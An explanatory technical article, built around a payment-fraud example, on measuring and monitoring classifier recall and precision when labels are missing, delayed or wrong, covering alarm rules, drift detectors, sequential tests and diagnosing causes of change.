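Whether the labelled cases represent the unlabelled ones depends on why labels are missing. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) uses the standard statistical term "missing completely at random" for labels whose absence has nothing to do with the cases, as when a disk failure destroys every tenth label. Recall calculated from the remaining labels is then right on average.

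Labels are confusingly called "missing at random" if their absence depends only on information the company has. For instance, investigators may review every payment above 1,000 euros but only a random tenth of the smaller ones. Large payments are then overrepresented among the labels, and the company can correct this by weighting the data so that each reviewed small payment counts ten times. In a simulation by Corbin and colleagues, true recall was 75%, but it appeared to be 63% when difficult cases were more likely to have labels and 85% when easy cases were. Weighting brought the estimate back to 75% in both cases.

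Weighting works only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. If investigators review all alerts and no passed payments, whether a label is missing depends only on the logged decision, so the labels are missing at random by definition. But the company still can't weight the passed payments, because weighting divides by the chance of getting a label, which is zero for them.

Labels are missing not at random if their absence depends on their true values, even after accounting for all the recorded data. This happens when cardholders report fraud but not legitimate purchases, or when an investigator picks cases on an accurate hunch and doesn't record the reason. A company can rarely tell from the data alone whether its labels are missing in this way.

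Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that a model's ranking of patients by risk can even reverse outside the labelled group. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whose heart arteries doctors had inspected with a catheter. The models predicted who would need a stent or bypass, with an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770. They then applied the models to patients who had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test. For serious cardiac events within 30 days, AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, so higher scores were associated with lower risk. The two AUROC ranges are for different outcomes because nobody had inspected the untested patients' arteries, but the models also tended to give lower scores to patients who died than to those who survived.

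According to the researchers, doctors rarely order a catheter examination for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually sick, and a model that sees only the ECG can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. One model, trained to recognise a condition that can leave the ECG normal (unstable angina), had an AUROC of 0.310 among untested patients, while models trained on three types of heart attack had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.709. In a simulation, weighting by the ECG signal alone didn't prevent the reversal. Weighting by the true chance of being tested did, but that chance depends on information the model doesn't have.

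### Bounds on recall

A company that can't count its misses can still calculate its best- and worst-case recall. Without any assumptions, the payment company might have missed anywhere from 0 to 98,210 frauds, so its recall is between 0.8% and 100%. Dervovic and Cashmore calculated such bounds for data with only 10% to 30% of labels missing and found them too wide to be useful.

To narrow the range, the company has to assume something about the passed payments. Suppose it is confident that between 0.1% and 0.5% of them are fraudulent:

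| Fraud among passed payments | Missed frauds | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 89.1% |
| 0.2% (the true figure) | 200 | 80.0% |
| 0.5% | 491 | 62.0% |

Recall is then between about 62% and 89%. This rules out a claim that the classifier catches 95% of fraud, but the range is little use for detecting a change. If the number of caught frauds halves to 400, the range becomes 45% to 80%, which overlaps the old one. The classifier may have become worse, or there may have been less fraud. The bounds also depend entirely on the assumed fraud rate among passed payments. If a new scam pushes that rate to 1%, true recall is below the range.

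### Filling in the missing labels

Dervovic and Cashmore propose a method that gives a range of plausible values instead of the extremes. It needs a calibrated score, meaning one that matches observed frequency, so that 70% of cases scored 0.7 are positive. The method has four steps:

1. Use the calibrated score as each unlabelled case's probability of being positive.
2. Draw a label for each of these cases at random, with that probability.
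3. Fill in the confusion matrix and calculate recall or another measure.
4. Repeat many times and look at the spread of the results.

A faster version skips the random draws and calculates an approximate bell curve instead. If the fraud probabilities of the payments the company passed add up to 200, most draws would contain between 172 and 228 missed frauds, putting recall between 77.8% and 82.3%.

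The researchers tested the method on six public datasets by hiding some of the labels. With 30% hidden completely at random and 100 draws, its average error was 1.0 percentage points for recall and 1.5 for precision, compared with 1.5 and 1.8 when the unlabelled cases were ignored. Calibration made a big difference. When they gave every missing label a 50% chance of being positive, the error for recall was 10.3 points.

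They also tested labels missing not at random, by varying the share of positives among the hidden labels. All the estimates got worse, and ignoring the unlabelled cases gave better estimates of recall than the method did. That is discouraging for fraud detection, where recall is the main unknown and labels are usually missing not at random. The payment company would also be missing over 98% of its labels if only alerts got them, compared with 30% in the tests.

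The range from the random draws can also be misleading, because it accounts for chance but not for bad calibration. If the probabilities are half as high as they should be, they add up to 100 missed frauds, and the method gives a recall between about 87% and 91%, a narrow range that excludes the true recall. To check the calibration of passed payments, the company needs labels for some of them, for example from a random review. Lenders face the same problem in reject inference, where they assign predicted outcomes to applicants they refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the available labels don't determine a model's average error without further assumptions.

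### Wrong labels

The example so far assumes that every label that arrives is correct. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and the classifier can influence which ones. The case software that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe shows investigators the fraud score next to each alert. The investigators call the cardholder before they decide, which should limit the influence of the score. But if the cardholder doesn't answer, they may rely on a score of 0.95 to decide. Suppose investigators wrongly confirm a tenth of the 990 false alerts. The table then shows 899 true positives, measured precision rises from 44.7% to 50.2%, and measured recall rises from 80% to 81.8%. Hiding the score until the investigator has decided would prevent it from influencing the label. Feng and colleagues mention a medical equivalent, in which a hospital is more likely to readmit emergency patients because a model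 had classified them as high-risk.

Labelling mistakes among passed payments distort measured recall more than mistakes among alerts, because there are many more passed payments. If cardholders dispute one in a thousand of their own purchases because they don't recognise them, they add 98 false reports to the 200 real ones, and recall appears to be 72.9%. The same error rate in investigators' labels for alerts would have little effect.

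To estimate how often reviewers are wrong, the company can give the same alerts to two of them. If they disagree on 10% of alerts and err independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5.3% of the time. These errors would nearly cancel out on the payment company's alerts, because each reviewer would clear about 42 frauds and confirm about 52 legitimate payments as fraud. Measured precision would be 45.3% instead of 44.7%. But reviewers who trust the same score may make the same mistakes, which don't appear as disagreement.

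Reviewers may also disagree because the question is unclear. If a customer sends money to a scammer, one reviewer may call the payment legitimate because the customer authorised it, and another may call it fraud because the customer was deceived. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes labels that record a fact from labels that record whether something breaks a rule, and warns against using factual labels to automate judgements about rule-breaking. If the payment company changes its definition of fraud, its confusion matrix will change even if the payments and the classifier stay the same. The log should therefore record which definition each reviewer used.

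Some cases have no correct label to find. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It uses the standard measures for patients with a known outcome and evaluates the others separately, against experts' guesses of what would have happened. A dashboard can likewise keep cases with guessed labels in a separate table.

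## Setting alarms on noisy counts

Suppose that after 120 days, the payment company has nearly all the labels for one Tuesday. Recall for that day is 78.5%, against a baseline of 80%. The classifier may have gotten worse, or Tuesday's frauds may have been slightly harder to catch by chance. An alarm rule specifies how large a drop must be, or how long it must last, before someone investigates.

### How much the counts move by chance

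The standard error of a rate is the typical size of its chance error. If the classifier catches each fraud independently with probability *p*, then over *n* frauds

standard error of recall = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The formula also works for the other rates, with *n* as the number of cases in the denominator:

| Measure | Baseline | Cases per day | Standard error, one day | Standard error, one hour |
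|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 1,000 frauds | 1.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Precision | 44.7% | 1,790 alerts | 1.2 points | 5.8 points |
| False positive rate | 1% | 99,000 legitimate payments | 0.03 points | 0.15 points |

Tuesday's recall is 1.2 standard errors below the baseline. A healthy classifier does that badly or worse on about one day in nine.

The cells also vary because the number of frauds changes from day to day. If frauds arrive independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so even if the classifier doesn't change, the company should expect 800 ± 28 true positives and 200 ± 14 false negatives. Alarms on rates avoid most of this variation.

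Recall is calculated from only the 1,000 or so fraudulent payments among each day's 100,000, so it is less certain than the total suggests. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, warn that a rare class leaves a measure uncertain even when the test set is large, and that this uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers. They use a beta-binomial model, which uses the counts seen so far to predict a range for future counts. If the company catches 34 of 42 frauds in one hour and knows nothing else about its classifier, the model predicts that it will usually catch between about 26 and 40 of the next 42, a recall of 62% to 95%.

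The company needs about 3,600 labelled frauds, or nearly four days' worth, to reduce the standard error to 0.67 points, which puts a two-point fall in recall three standard errors below the baseline. With that many, a fall of this size has only a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, because measured recall lands above the limit as often as below it. A 90% chance takes about 7,500 frauds. These figures treat the 80% baseline as exact. If the baseline comes from a single week, it has its own standard error of 0.5 points, and the company needs 7,400 frauds instead of 3,600. A 90-day baseline adds only about 150 to the 3,600.

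All these figures are too optimistic when frauds arrive in groups. In a public set of card payments that Prati and de Faria used, 37.5% of pairs of consecutive frauds were less than about a minute apart. If each gang makes ten similar payments and the classifier catches all or none of them, 1,000 frauds carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error of daily recall is 4 points instead of 1.3. The company can check for this by comparing the past variation in daily recall with what the formula predicts.

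Much of the movement in a performance chart may be variation of this kind. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) studied models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. He kept each month's loans and the number of early repayments, but redrew at random which loans were repaid early, using a fixed link between score and outcome. For a model retrained every year, chance and the changing mix of loans were enough to reproduce 78% of the variance in monthly AUROC between 2004 and 2015 (95% interval: 57% to 100%).

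### Label delay plus accumulation time

The time to detect a fall is the label delay plus the time it takes to accumulate enough labelled frauds. The company can shorten the delay by correcting young cohorts with its reporting curve, but corrected figures are noisier. For a two-point fall and a limit of three standard errors, the trade-off looks like this:

| Age of cohorts used | Standard error of one day's recall | Days of fraud needed | Total time to detection |
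|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.1 points | 10.3 | about 11 days |
| 30 days | 1.5 points | 5.1 | about 35 days |
| 120 days | 1.3 points | 3.6 | about 124 days |

The youngest cohorts are clearly the best choice for the alarm, provided the reporting curve holds. Even a rise from 30% to 33% in the share of misses reported within a day would lower corrected recall by 1.6 points, which is most of the fall the company wants to detect. It therefore makes sense to treat a small fall in young cohorts as provisional and check it again at 30 days. A change in reporting habits is much less likely to explain a fall of 20 points.

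Experiments confirm that the label delay adds directly to the detection time. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, built a monitor that detected a change in the relation between inputs and labels after 1,300 cases. When he delayed the labels by 1,000 and 2,000 cases, detection took 2,300 and 3,300 cases. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* reports the same pattern with a delay of 10,000 cases. With long delays, the alarm can come too late to matter. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when precision falls more than 5% below its baseline. With immediate labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began, and with a one-week delay, it came several steps later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alarm came during the simulated period.

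### What repeated looking costs

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of checks on a healthy classifier. If the company tests recall every hour, it makes 720 checks in a 30-day month and can expect 36 false alarms. Testing the false positive rate every hour as well raises that to 72. Staff who receive false alarms every day will probably stop investigating them.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used random zeros and ones to demonstrate the problem with repeated checks. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound for the average, with a permitted error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as data came in, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon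 passed 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checks. To keep that chance at 5% over a month, each of the 720 checks can have a chance of about 0.007%, so hourly recall has to fall about 24 points, to 56%, before the alarm goes off. If monitoring has no end date, the company can give the *i*-th check a share proportional to 1/i², which keeps the total at 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried this and got looser bounds than with a method designed for continuous checking, because the division doesn't account for how similar successive checks are.

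Prati and de Faria set the limit by simulation instead. They ran their monitor on many simulated streams in which nothing changed and chose the limit that only 5% of the streams ever crossed. This works for any measure and any schedule of checks, but the simulated frauds have to be as clustered as the real ones, or the limit will be too tight.

### Thresholds, control charts and cumulative sums

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when recall falls below a fixed threshold, say 75%. This suits a minimum that the company has promised to a bank or must otherwise meet. But the rule ignores how many frauds recall is calculated from. A healthy classifier's daily recall almost never drops below 75% by chance, but its hourly recall does in about a fifth of hours.

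A control chart, a method from factory quality control, adjusts the limit to the number of cases. With baseline recall *r₀* and *n* frauds in the period, the alarm goes off if

recall < r₀ − 3 × √(r₀ × (1 − r₀) / n)

The lower limit on recall is 76.2% on an ordinary day and 68% on a holiday with 100 frauds. Control charts are good at detecting sudden, large failures and are easy to explain to staff. They usually also have an upper limit, which is useful because an apparent improvement in recall may mean that fraud reports are going missing.

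Each point on a control chart stands alone, so the chart can miss a small fall that lasts for weeks. A cumulative sum adds the shortfalls together:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + (r₀ − recall today) − k)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from adding up, and is often set to half the fall the company wants to detect. For a two-point fall, *k* would be 1 point and *h* could be 4 points. Suppose recall on four successive days is 78.5%, 77.2%, 79.1% and 76.8%. The sum goes from 0.5 to 2.3 to 2.2 to 4.4, so the alarm goes off on the fourth day, even though recall is never below the control chart's limit.

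With one check per day, the three rules compare as follows (times are averages, counted in days of labelled payments):

| Rule | False alarms | Recall falls to 78% | Recall falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 75% | Once in decades | 91 days | 1 day |
| Control chart, lower limit only | About once in two years | 12 days | 1 day |
| Cumulative sum, k = 1, h = 4 | About once in two years | 5 days | 1 day |

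The cumulative sum depends heavily on an accurate baseline. If true recall has always been 79% and the company believes it is 80%, the sum does not tend to return to zero, and it triggers a false alarm about once every 19 days.

Daily checks can also miss a failure that is severe but short. If a software fault lets every fraud through for one hour, recall is 0% for that hour but still about 76.7% for the day, just inside the control limit. An alarm that goes off when hourly recall falls below 50% would catch this and would almost never go off by chance, so it works well alongside a daily cumulative sum.

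### Older detectors that follow the error rate

Researchers who work on data streams have long used detectors that read one sequence, whether each prediction was right or wrong. The Drift Detection Method (DDM, 2004) tracks the error rate *p* and its standard error *s*, remembers the values from the moment when p + s was lowest, and signals a change when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

EDDM, a later variant of DDM, tracks the distance between errors. ADWIN (2007) keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. The Page-Hinkley test is a form of cumulative sum.

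These detectors suit balanced classes and immediate labels, and fraud detection has neither. The payment company's classifier makes about 1,190 errors a day, with a standard error of 34. If recall falls by two points, the classifier makes 20 more errors a day, and the total would take about 26 days to move by three standard errors. Recall itself would move that far in under four days. If fraud doubles and the classifier performs exactly as before, it makes 1,380 errors a day, which is 5.5 standard errors above normal, so the detector would raise a false alarm on the first day.

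In tests where only prevalence changed, Prati and de Faria found the same weakness. Detectors based on the error rate raised extra false alarms, but one that tracked recall and the false positive rate separately did not. F1 has the same problem. When they reduced the share of positives from 50% to 5%, F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.36, although recall and the false positive rate moved by less than one percentage point.

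The default settings are also unreliable. Oda tested the detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with ten runs for each type of stream. DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing changed. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream, and its delays in the others ranged from 56 to 5,320 cases. Oda then looked for settings that gave no false alarms on unchanging streams. He found none for DDM or EDDM. He found one for Page-Hinkley, but with it Page-Hinkley missed every change in the type of stream where ADWIN had missed 60%. Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but an 80% false alarm rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

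Responding to an alarm can do harm when labels arrive late. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes an experiment in which Android malware classifiers updated themselves after a drift alarm. Drift detectors improved the detection rate a lot when labels were immediate. But when labels were delayed, classifiers with drift detectors such as ADWIN caught less malware than those without them, because by the time of the alarm they were learning from outdated examples.

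### Tests that stay valid at every look

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a rule that the company can check after every label without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It works for any error measure with a fixed range. Here it is for the miss rate, the share of frauds that the classifier misses:

1. Measure the miss rate on a baseline sample and calculate an upper bound *U* for the true baseline rate. The permitted chance that *U* is too low is *δ₁*.
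2. Choose a tolerance *ε*, the increase that the company is willing to ignore.
3. As labels come in, calculate a lower bound *L* for the average miss rate since monitoring began. The permitted chance that *L* is *ever* too high is *δ₂*.
4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

As long as the average miss rate stays within the tolerance, the chance that the rule ever raises a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, no matter how often the company checks.

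One way to construct the lower bound in step 3 is to bet against a claim about the miss rate, for example that it is at most 25%. The company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 euro and multiplies it by 1.6 for every missed fraud and by 0.8 for every caught one. If the miss rate is exactly 25%, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20. If the classifier misses 40% of frauds, the stake typically grows by more than 5% per fraud and reaches 20 euros after about 55 of them. The company can then reject the claim. The lower bound is the highest miss rate that it can reject. This version assumes a constant miss rate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound for an average that drifts.

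The rule tolerates somewhat more than *ε* in practice. Suppose the baseline is one week with 7,000 frauds, *δ₁* is 2.5% and the tolerance *ε* is five points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a *U* of 21.6%, so there is no alarm until *L* exceeds 26.6%. If the miss rate settles at 26%, six points above the true baseline of 20%, the rule will most likely never trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that take the variance of the data into account.

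In their simulations, the classifier's accuracy depended on prevalence. They took a baseline of 1,000 cases, allowed a five-point increase in the error rate and supplied up to 2,000 new cases, repeating each setting 250 times. The rule raised an alarm more often, and after fewer cases, when the shift hurt accuracy more. They also tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten points. It consistently set off the alarm when the digits were shifted and distorted, but not when they were blurred or had zigzag lines drawn over them. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. As intended, the rule ignored visible changes that did little harm to accuracy.

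According to Podkopaev and Ramdas, the method also works when labels arrive late, but their experiments supply labels in batches of 50 with no delay. If the payment company entered each label on arrival, a temporary surge in fraud could push the measured miss rate to 33%, as in the earlier example with label dates, and the 5% limit on false alarms doesn't cover that kind of error. Entering only mature cohorts would avoid most of the bias but would mean waiting out the full label delay.

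*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports detection times for the rule, as a comparison for its own method, which adds synthetic labels. The rule received one labelled case per step. For an image classifier under increasing noise, the true risk passed the allowed level at step 600 and the alarm came at around step 800. For a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, the risk passed the allowed level at step 280 and the alarm came at around step 530. The rule therefore needed about 200 to 250 labelled cases to raise an alarm after the risk passed the allowed level, even with a permitted false alarm rate of 25%.

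### When a long good record hides a failure

Like a cumulative chart of recall, the rule averages everything since monitoring began, so it gets slower the longer the classifier has worked well. Suppose the payment company's classifier misses 20% of frauds for 300 days and then suddenly misses 40%. After another 100 days, the average is

(300 × 20% + 100 × 40%) / 400 = 25%

Only then has the average risen by the five points that the company tolerates. In the meantime the classifier has missed 20,000 more frauds than it would have at the old rate, and the alarm still has to wait for the statistical margin and the label delay. In general, after *T* good days and a jump of *J* points, the average needs

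T × ε / (J − ε)

days to cross the tolerance. After 30 good days instead of 300, the answer is 10 days.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) test the current risk instead of the average. For each case, they multiply a stake by 1 + *λ* × (loss − limit), where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and *λ* sets the size of the bet. The factors 1.6 and 0.8 above come from a limit of 25% and a *λ* of 0.8. On images with a growing share of outliers, this method raised the alarm sooner than adding up the same evidence. It also kept to the permitted false alarm rate, while a plain running average exceeded it.

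Still, past data also slows this test, and Timans and colleagues show that later shifts take longer to detect. With a fixed bet, the stake shrinks throughout the good period and has to recover before the test can raise an alarm. Their preferred formula avoids this by betting nothing while the average of past losses is below the limit. With a limit of 25% and the full 300-day history, however, it would start betting only when the average passes the limit, after the same 100 days.

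One way to shorten the delay is to discard old data. In the example, the average miss rate rises five points within 7.5 days with a 30-day window, and in less than two days with a 7-day window. But using less data makes the average noisier, and Timans and colleagues found that windows shortened the delay but increased the risk of false alarms. Prati and de Faria also consider exponential fading, where each new case slightly reduces the weight of all earlier ones, so old results lose influence gradually instead of being dropped when they leave the window.

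They also recommend counting positive cases, rather than days, to decide how much past data to include when calculating recall. Suppose there are 2,000 frauds a day in one week, with a recall of 80%, and 500 a day in the next, with a recall of 40%. Recall over the two weeks is 72%, because the first week has four times as many frauds. Recall over the latest 3,500 frauds, which are all from the second week, is 40%.

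The other solution is to start a new test every day, keep the old ones running and raise an alarm when any of them does. A test that began on the day of the jump has no good record to overcome. The guarantee is weaker, though, because a company that keeps starting tests will eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classic result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ, which is only 20 days if each test has a permitted error of 5%. For an average of at least a year, each test needs a permitted error of 1 in 365, so the stake has to reach 365 euros instead of 20. Because the stake grows by multiplication, reaching 365 euros takes about 109 frauds at a 40% miss rate, compared with 55 to reach 20 euros. Both are a small fraction of one day's frauds. The cumulative sum also restarts, discarding the good record each time it returns to zero.

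Xu ran both kinds of test on the mortgage models for January 2016 to August 2025. The test with a fixed start checked whether the strength of the link between score and outcome had fallen below a set tolerance, and it never raised an alarm. The test with monthly restarts checked for any change in that link. It signalled a weakening in April 2018 for the model left unchanged since 2015, and a strengthening in August 2019 for the model retrained every year. Because the two tests checked for different things, the comparison doesn't show that restarts alone caused the different results. In an earlier period, the restarted test had also signalled a change for the retrained model in January 2005, the month of its first retraining after monitoring began. A company that replaces its classifier should therefore start a new baseline on the same day, or the alarm may only reflect the replacement.

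## Finding the cause of a change in the matrix

An alarm shows that a measure has changed, but the right response depends on why. A stale input needs a pipeline repair, a new mix of customers may need retraining, and a drop in fraud needs no repair. The cause is often hard to find. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. The most common difficulty, which came up in 31 of them, was locating a fault among connected components.

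The shape of the change narrows the search. In the payment company's table, the label determines a payment's row and the classifier's decision determines its column. Faulty labels therefore move payments between rows, and changed decisions move them between columns. A practical order of checks is:

| | Suspect | What moves | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labels or review policy | Payments change rows, while the totals of alerts and passes stay the same | Relabel a sample under one fixed rule |
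| 2 | Model version or threshold | Payments change columns, while the totals of frauds and legitimate payments stay the same | Recompute the table with the old version or threshold |
| 3 | Broken inputs | Payments change columns, but only those with damaged inputs | Compare payments with damaged and intact inputs |
| 4 | Prevalence | A row grows or shrinks, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same | Calculate the precision to expect at the new prevalence |
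| 5 | Population | Overall rates move, while rates within each segment stay the same | Recompute the rates with the old mix of segments |
| 6 | Relation between input and label | Payments change rows, and rates within segments move | Rule out the others, then compare fraud rates for similar payments |

The first three causes are common and arise inside the company, where logs can often confirm them within hours. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, e-commerce and other industries, and faulty data was the dominant kind of failure in six. Medical researchers tend to emphasize other causes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* names changes in patient characteristics and in outcome prevalence as the two primary ones. Even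 where those causes dominate, it makes sense to check the data first, because retraining on damaged data carries the damage into the next model. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose a similar sequence: find the responsible subsystem, then the faulty component, and look for an outside explanation only if neither accounts for the change. They illustrate the sequence with an invented example but don't test it.

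### Labels and review policy

Suppose investigators start closing alerts as legitimate if the cardholder doesn't answer within a day, and this wrongly clears a fifth of the 800 frauds the classifier catches. The table then shows 640 true positives and 1,150 false positives. Precision falls from 44.7% to 35.8% and recall from 80% to 76.2%, but the number of alerts stays at 1,790 because the classifier's decisions haven't changed.

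To check, the company can have investigators relabel 500 alerts from before the change and 500 from after, using the same rule. If about 45% of the alerts in both samples are fraudulent, the classifier's precision has not changed. A real nine-point difference would be almost three standard errors, so samples of this size are just about large enough to detect it.

A label problem can also look like a change in prevalence. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* points out that the recorded incidence of a disease can change because a hospital modified its coding system or protocol. For the payment company, the lost or late fraud reports described earlier can have the same effect.

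### Model version and threshold

If an engineer lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 90% and the false positive rate to 3%, the table shows 900 true positives and 2,970 false positives, and precision falls to 23.3%. Recomputing the table from the logged scores at the old threshold gives the original counts, which confirms that the new threshold caused the change. If the company has deployed a new model, it can run the old version on the same logged inputs and compare the two tables.

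These checks are easy, but someone has to think of them. A practitioner in the focus groups said their team tracked configuration versions but didn't automatically match them with changes in the monitored figures. Other teams had kept an old threshold after improving the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing performance whenever someone retrains a model or changes a threshold or the input mapping.

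Comparing the classifier with a second decision-maker on the same cases can help rule out other explanations for a change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on an AI system that was flagging too many women for further tests. After the researchers reset its threshold, the share it flagged at one screening service fell from 11.3% to 6.7%. (The paper calls this share the "recall rate", which is unrelated to recall as a measure.) The share flagged by human first readers rose slightly over the same period, from 3.8% to 4.7%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to a healthier group of women.

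### Broken inputs

Suppose the merchant's country goes missing for 10% of payments. For those payments, recall drops to 30% and the false positive rate rises to 4%, while the classifier works normally on the rest. Overall, it catches 750 frauds and raises 1,287 false alerts, so recall is 75%, the false positive rate 1.3% and precision 36.8%. A changed threshold can't explain why recall fell while the false positive rate rose, because it moves both in the same direction. Splitting the table by whether the country is present shows that performance fell only where it is missing.

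It is hard to know which input to split by. In one incident from the focus groups, the effects of a configuration change at the point where data entered the system passed through several processing stages and eventually increased false positives. The team needed two weeks to trace the cause. Another team took a few months to notice that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. *Validation is not enough*, a study of deployed clinical AI, uses three indicators for faults of this kind: how many inputs are missing, how late the data arrive and which inputs are available.

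An input can also be present but mean something different. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that predicts hospital readmission. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% overall when it was moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the patients. The paper's method, SHIFT, searches for subgroups with a large fall in performance and then tests which inputs could explain it. It pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals were extracting from their records differently. After they corrected this, SHIFT no longer found a significant fall due to changed inputs in any subgroup.

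### Prevalence

If fraud halves to 500 a day and the classifier performs as before, it catches 400 frauds, misses 100 and raises 995 false alerts. Recall is still 80% and the false positive rate still 1%, but precision falls from 44.7% to 28.7%. That drop is about 12 standard errors, so any reasonable alarm on precision goes off on the first day, although nothing is wrong with the classifier.

Precision alone can't distinguish this from a serious failure. In the earlier example where fraudsters switch to small grocery purchases, the investigators see almost the same numbers:

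| | Ordinary day | Fraud halves | Classifier misses more fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| False positives | 990 | 995 | 990 |
| Precision | 44.7% | 28.7% | 28.8% |
| False negatives | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Recall shown after one day | 93.0% | 93.0% | 69.0% |

The two cases differ in the number of missed frauds. If cardholders report the usual 30% of them within a day, the company will have 180 reports in the bad case and only 30 in the harmless one. One-day recall therefore distinguishes the two cases, unless a reporting backlog delays these reports.

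Once the company has an estimate of prevalence *p*, it can calculate the precision to expect from an unchanged classifier with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

expected precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

At a prevalence of 0.5%, this gives an expected precision of 28.7%. An alarm on the gap between measured and expected precision would not go off when only prevalence changes.

### Population

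Suppose on one day in July, 10,000 of the 100,000 payments are foreign. They include 200 of the 1,000 frauds, and the classifier catches 60% of these, compared with 85% of domestic frauds. On a day in August, foreign payments have doubled to 20,000 and domestic payments have fallen to 80,000. The fraud rate in each segment is the same as before, so there are now 711 domestic and 400 foreign frauds. Overall recall falls from 80% to 76%, although it hasn't changed in either segment.

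The company can split any change in recall into two parts:

change in recall = Σ (new share − old share) × old recall + Σ new share × (new recall − old recall)

The sums run over the segments, and "share" means a segment's share of all frauds. Foreign frauds rise from 20% to 36% of the total, so the first part is 0.16 × 60 − 0.16 × 85 = −4 points. The second part is zero, so the new mix explains the entire fall. August's rates combined with July's mix would give 80% again.

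This works only if the segments capture what changed. If foreign payments also shift from hotels to online shops, recall within the foreign segment may change, which looks like a classifier problem until someone splits the segment further. The change in mix may also be temporary. One team in the focus groups retrained on data affected by a temporary event, and performance fell when the event ended.

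Prevalence and population often change together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes a company whose customer losses rise in some US states and fall in others, which is neither pure label shift nor pure covariate shift. The paper also explains that inputs alone can't identify the cause in general, because they can stay the same while their labels change in any way.

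### Separating population change from data faults

A change in the population and a data fault can produce the same inputs. If a music streaming service records less listening, its users may be losing interest, or a failed join may be filling the activity fields with zeros. Users are more likely to cancel in the first case but not in the second.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured what happens when a team assumes the wrong cause. They estimated the F1 of a model that predicts cancellations, without using current labels. The table gives the average error of the estimate:

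| What really changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the data broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join set activity to zero in half the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each assumption works well when it is correct, but when it is wrong, the estimate is worse than if the team had assumed nothing had changed.

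Their solution is to reproduce both changes on older data with known labels:

1. Use pipeline records, such as whether each join succeeded and how old each data snapshot was, to find out which inputs are damaged and how often.
2. Damage the older data in the same way.
3. Reweight the older cases to match the current population, using only inputs that are still reliable.
4. Run the model on the result and calculate its performance.
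5. Undo one fault and run the model again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

When inputs were missing in the cancellation data, the average error for F1 was 6.8 percentage points if the researchers reproduced both changes, 9.5 if they reproduced only the population change, 10.2 if they reproduced only the fault, and 11.2 if they assumed no change. Reproducing both changes also gave the lowest error for most of the other datasets and measures, but assuming no change did slightly better for F1 in the loan-default data with missing inputs.

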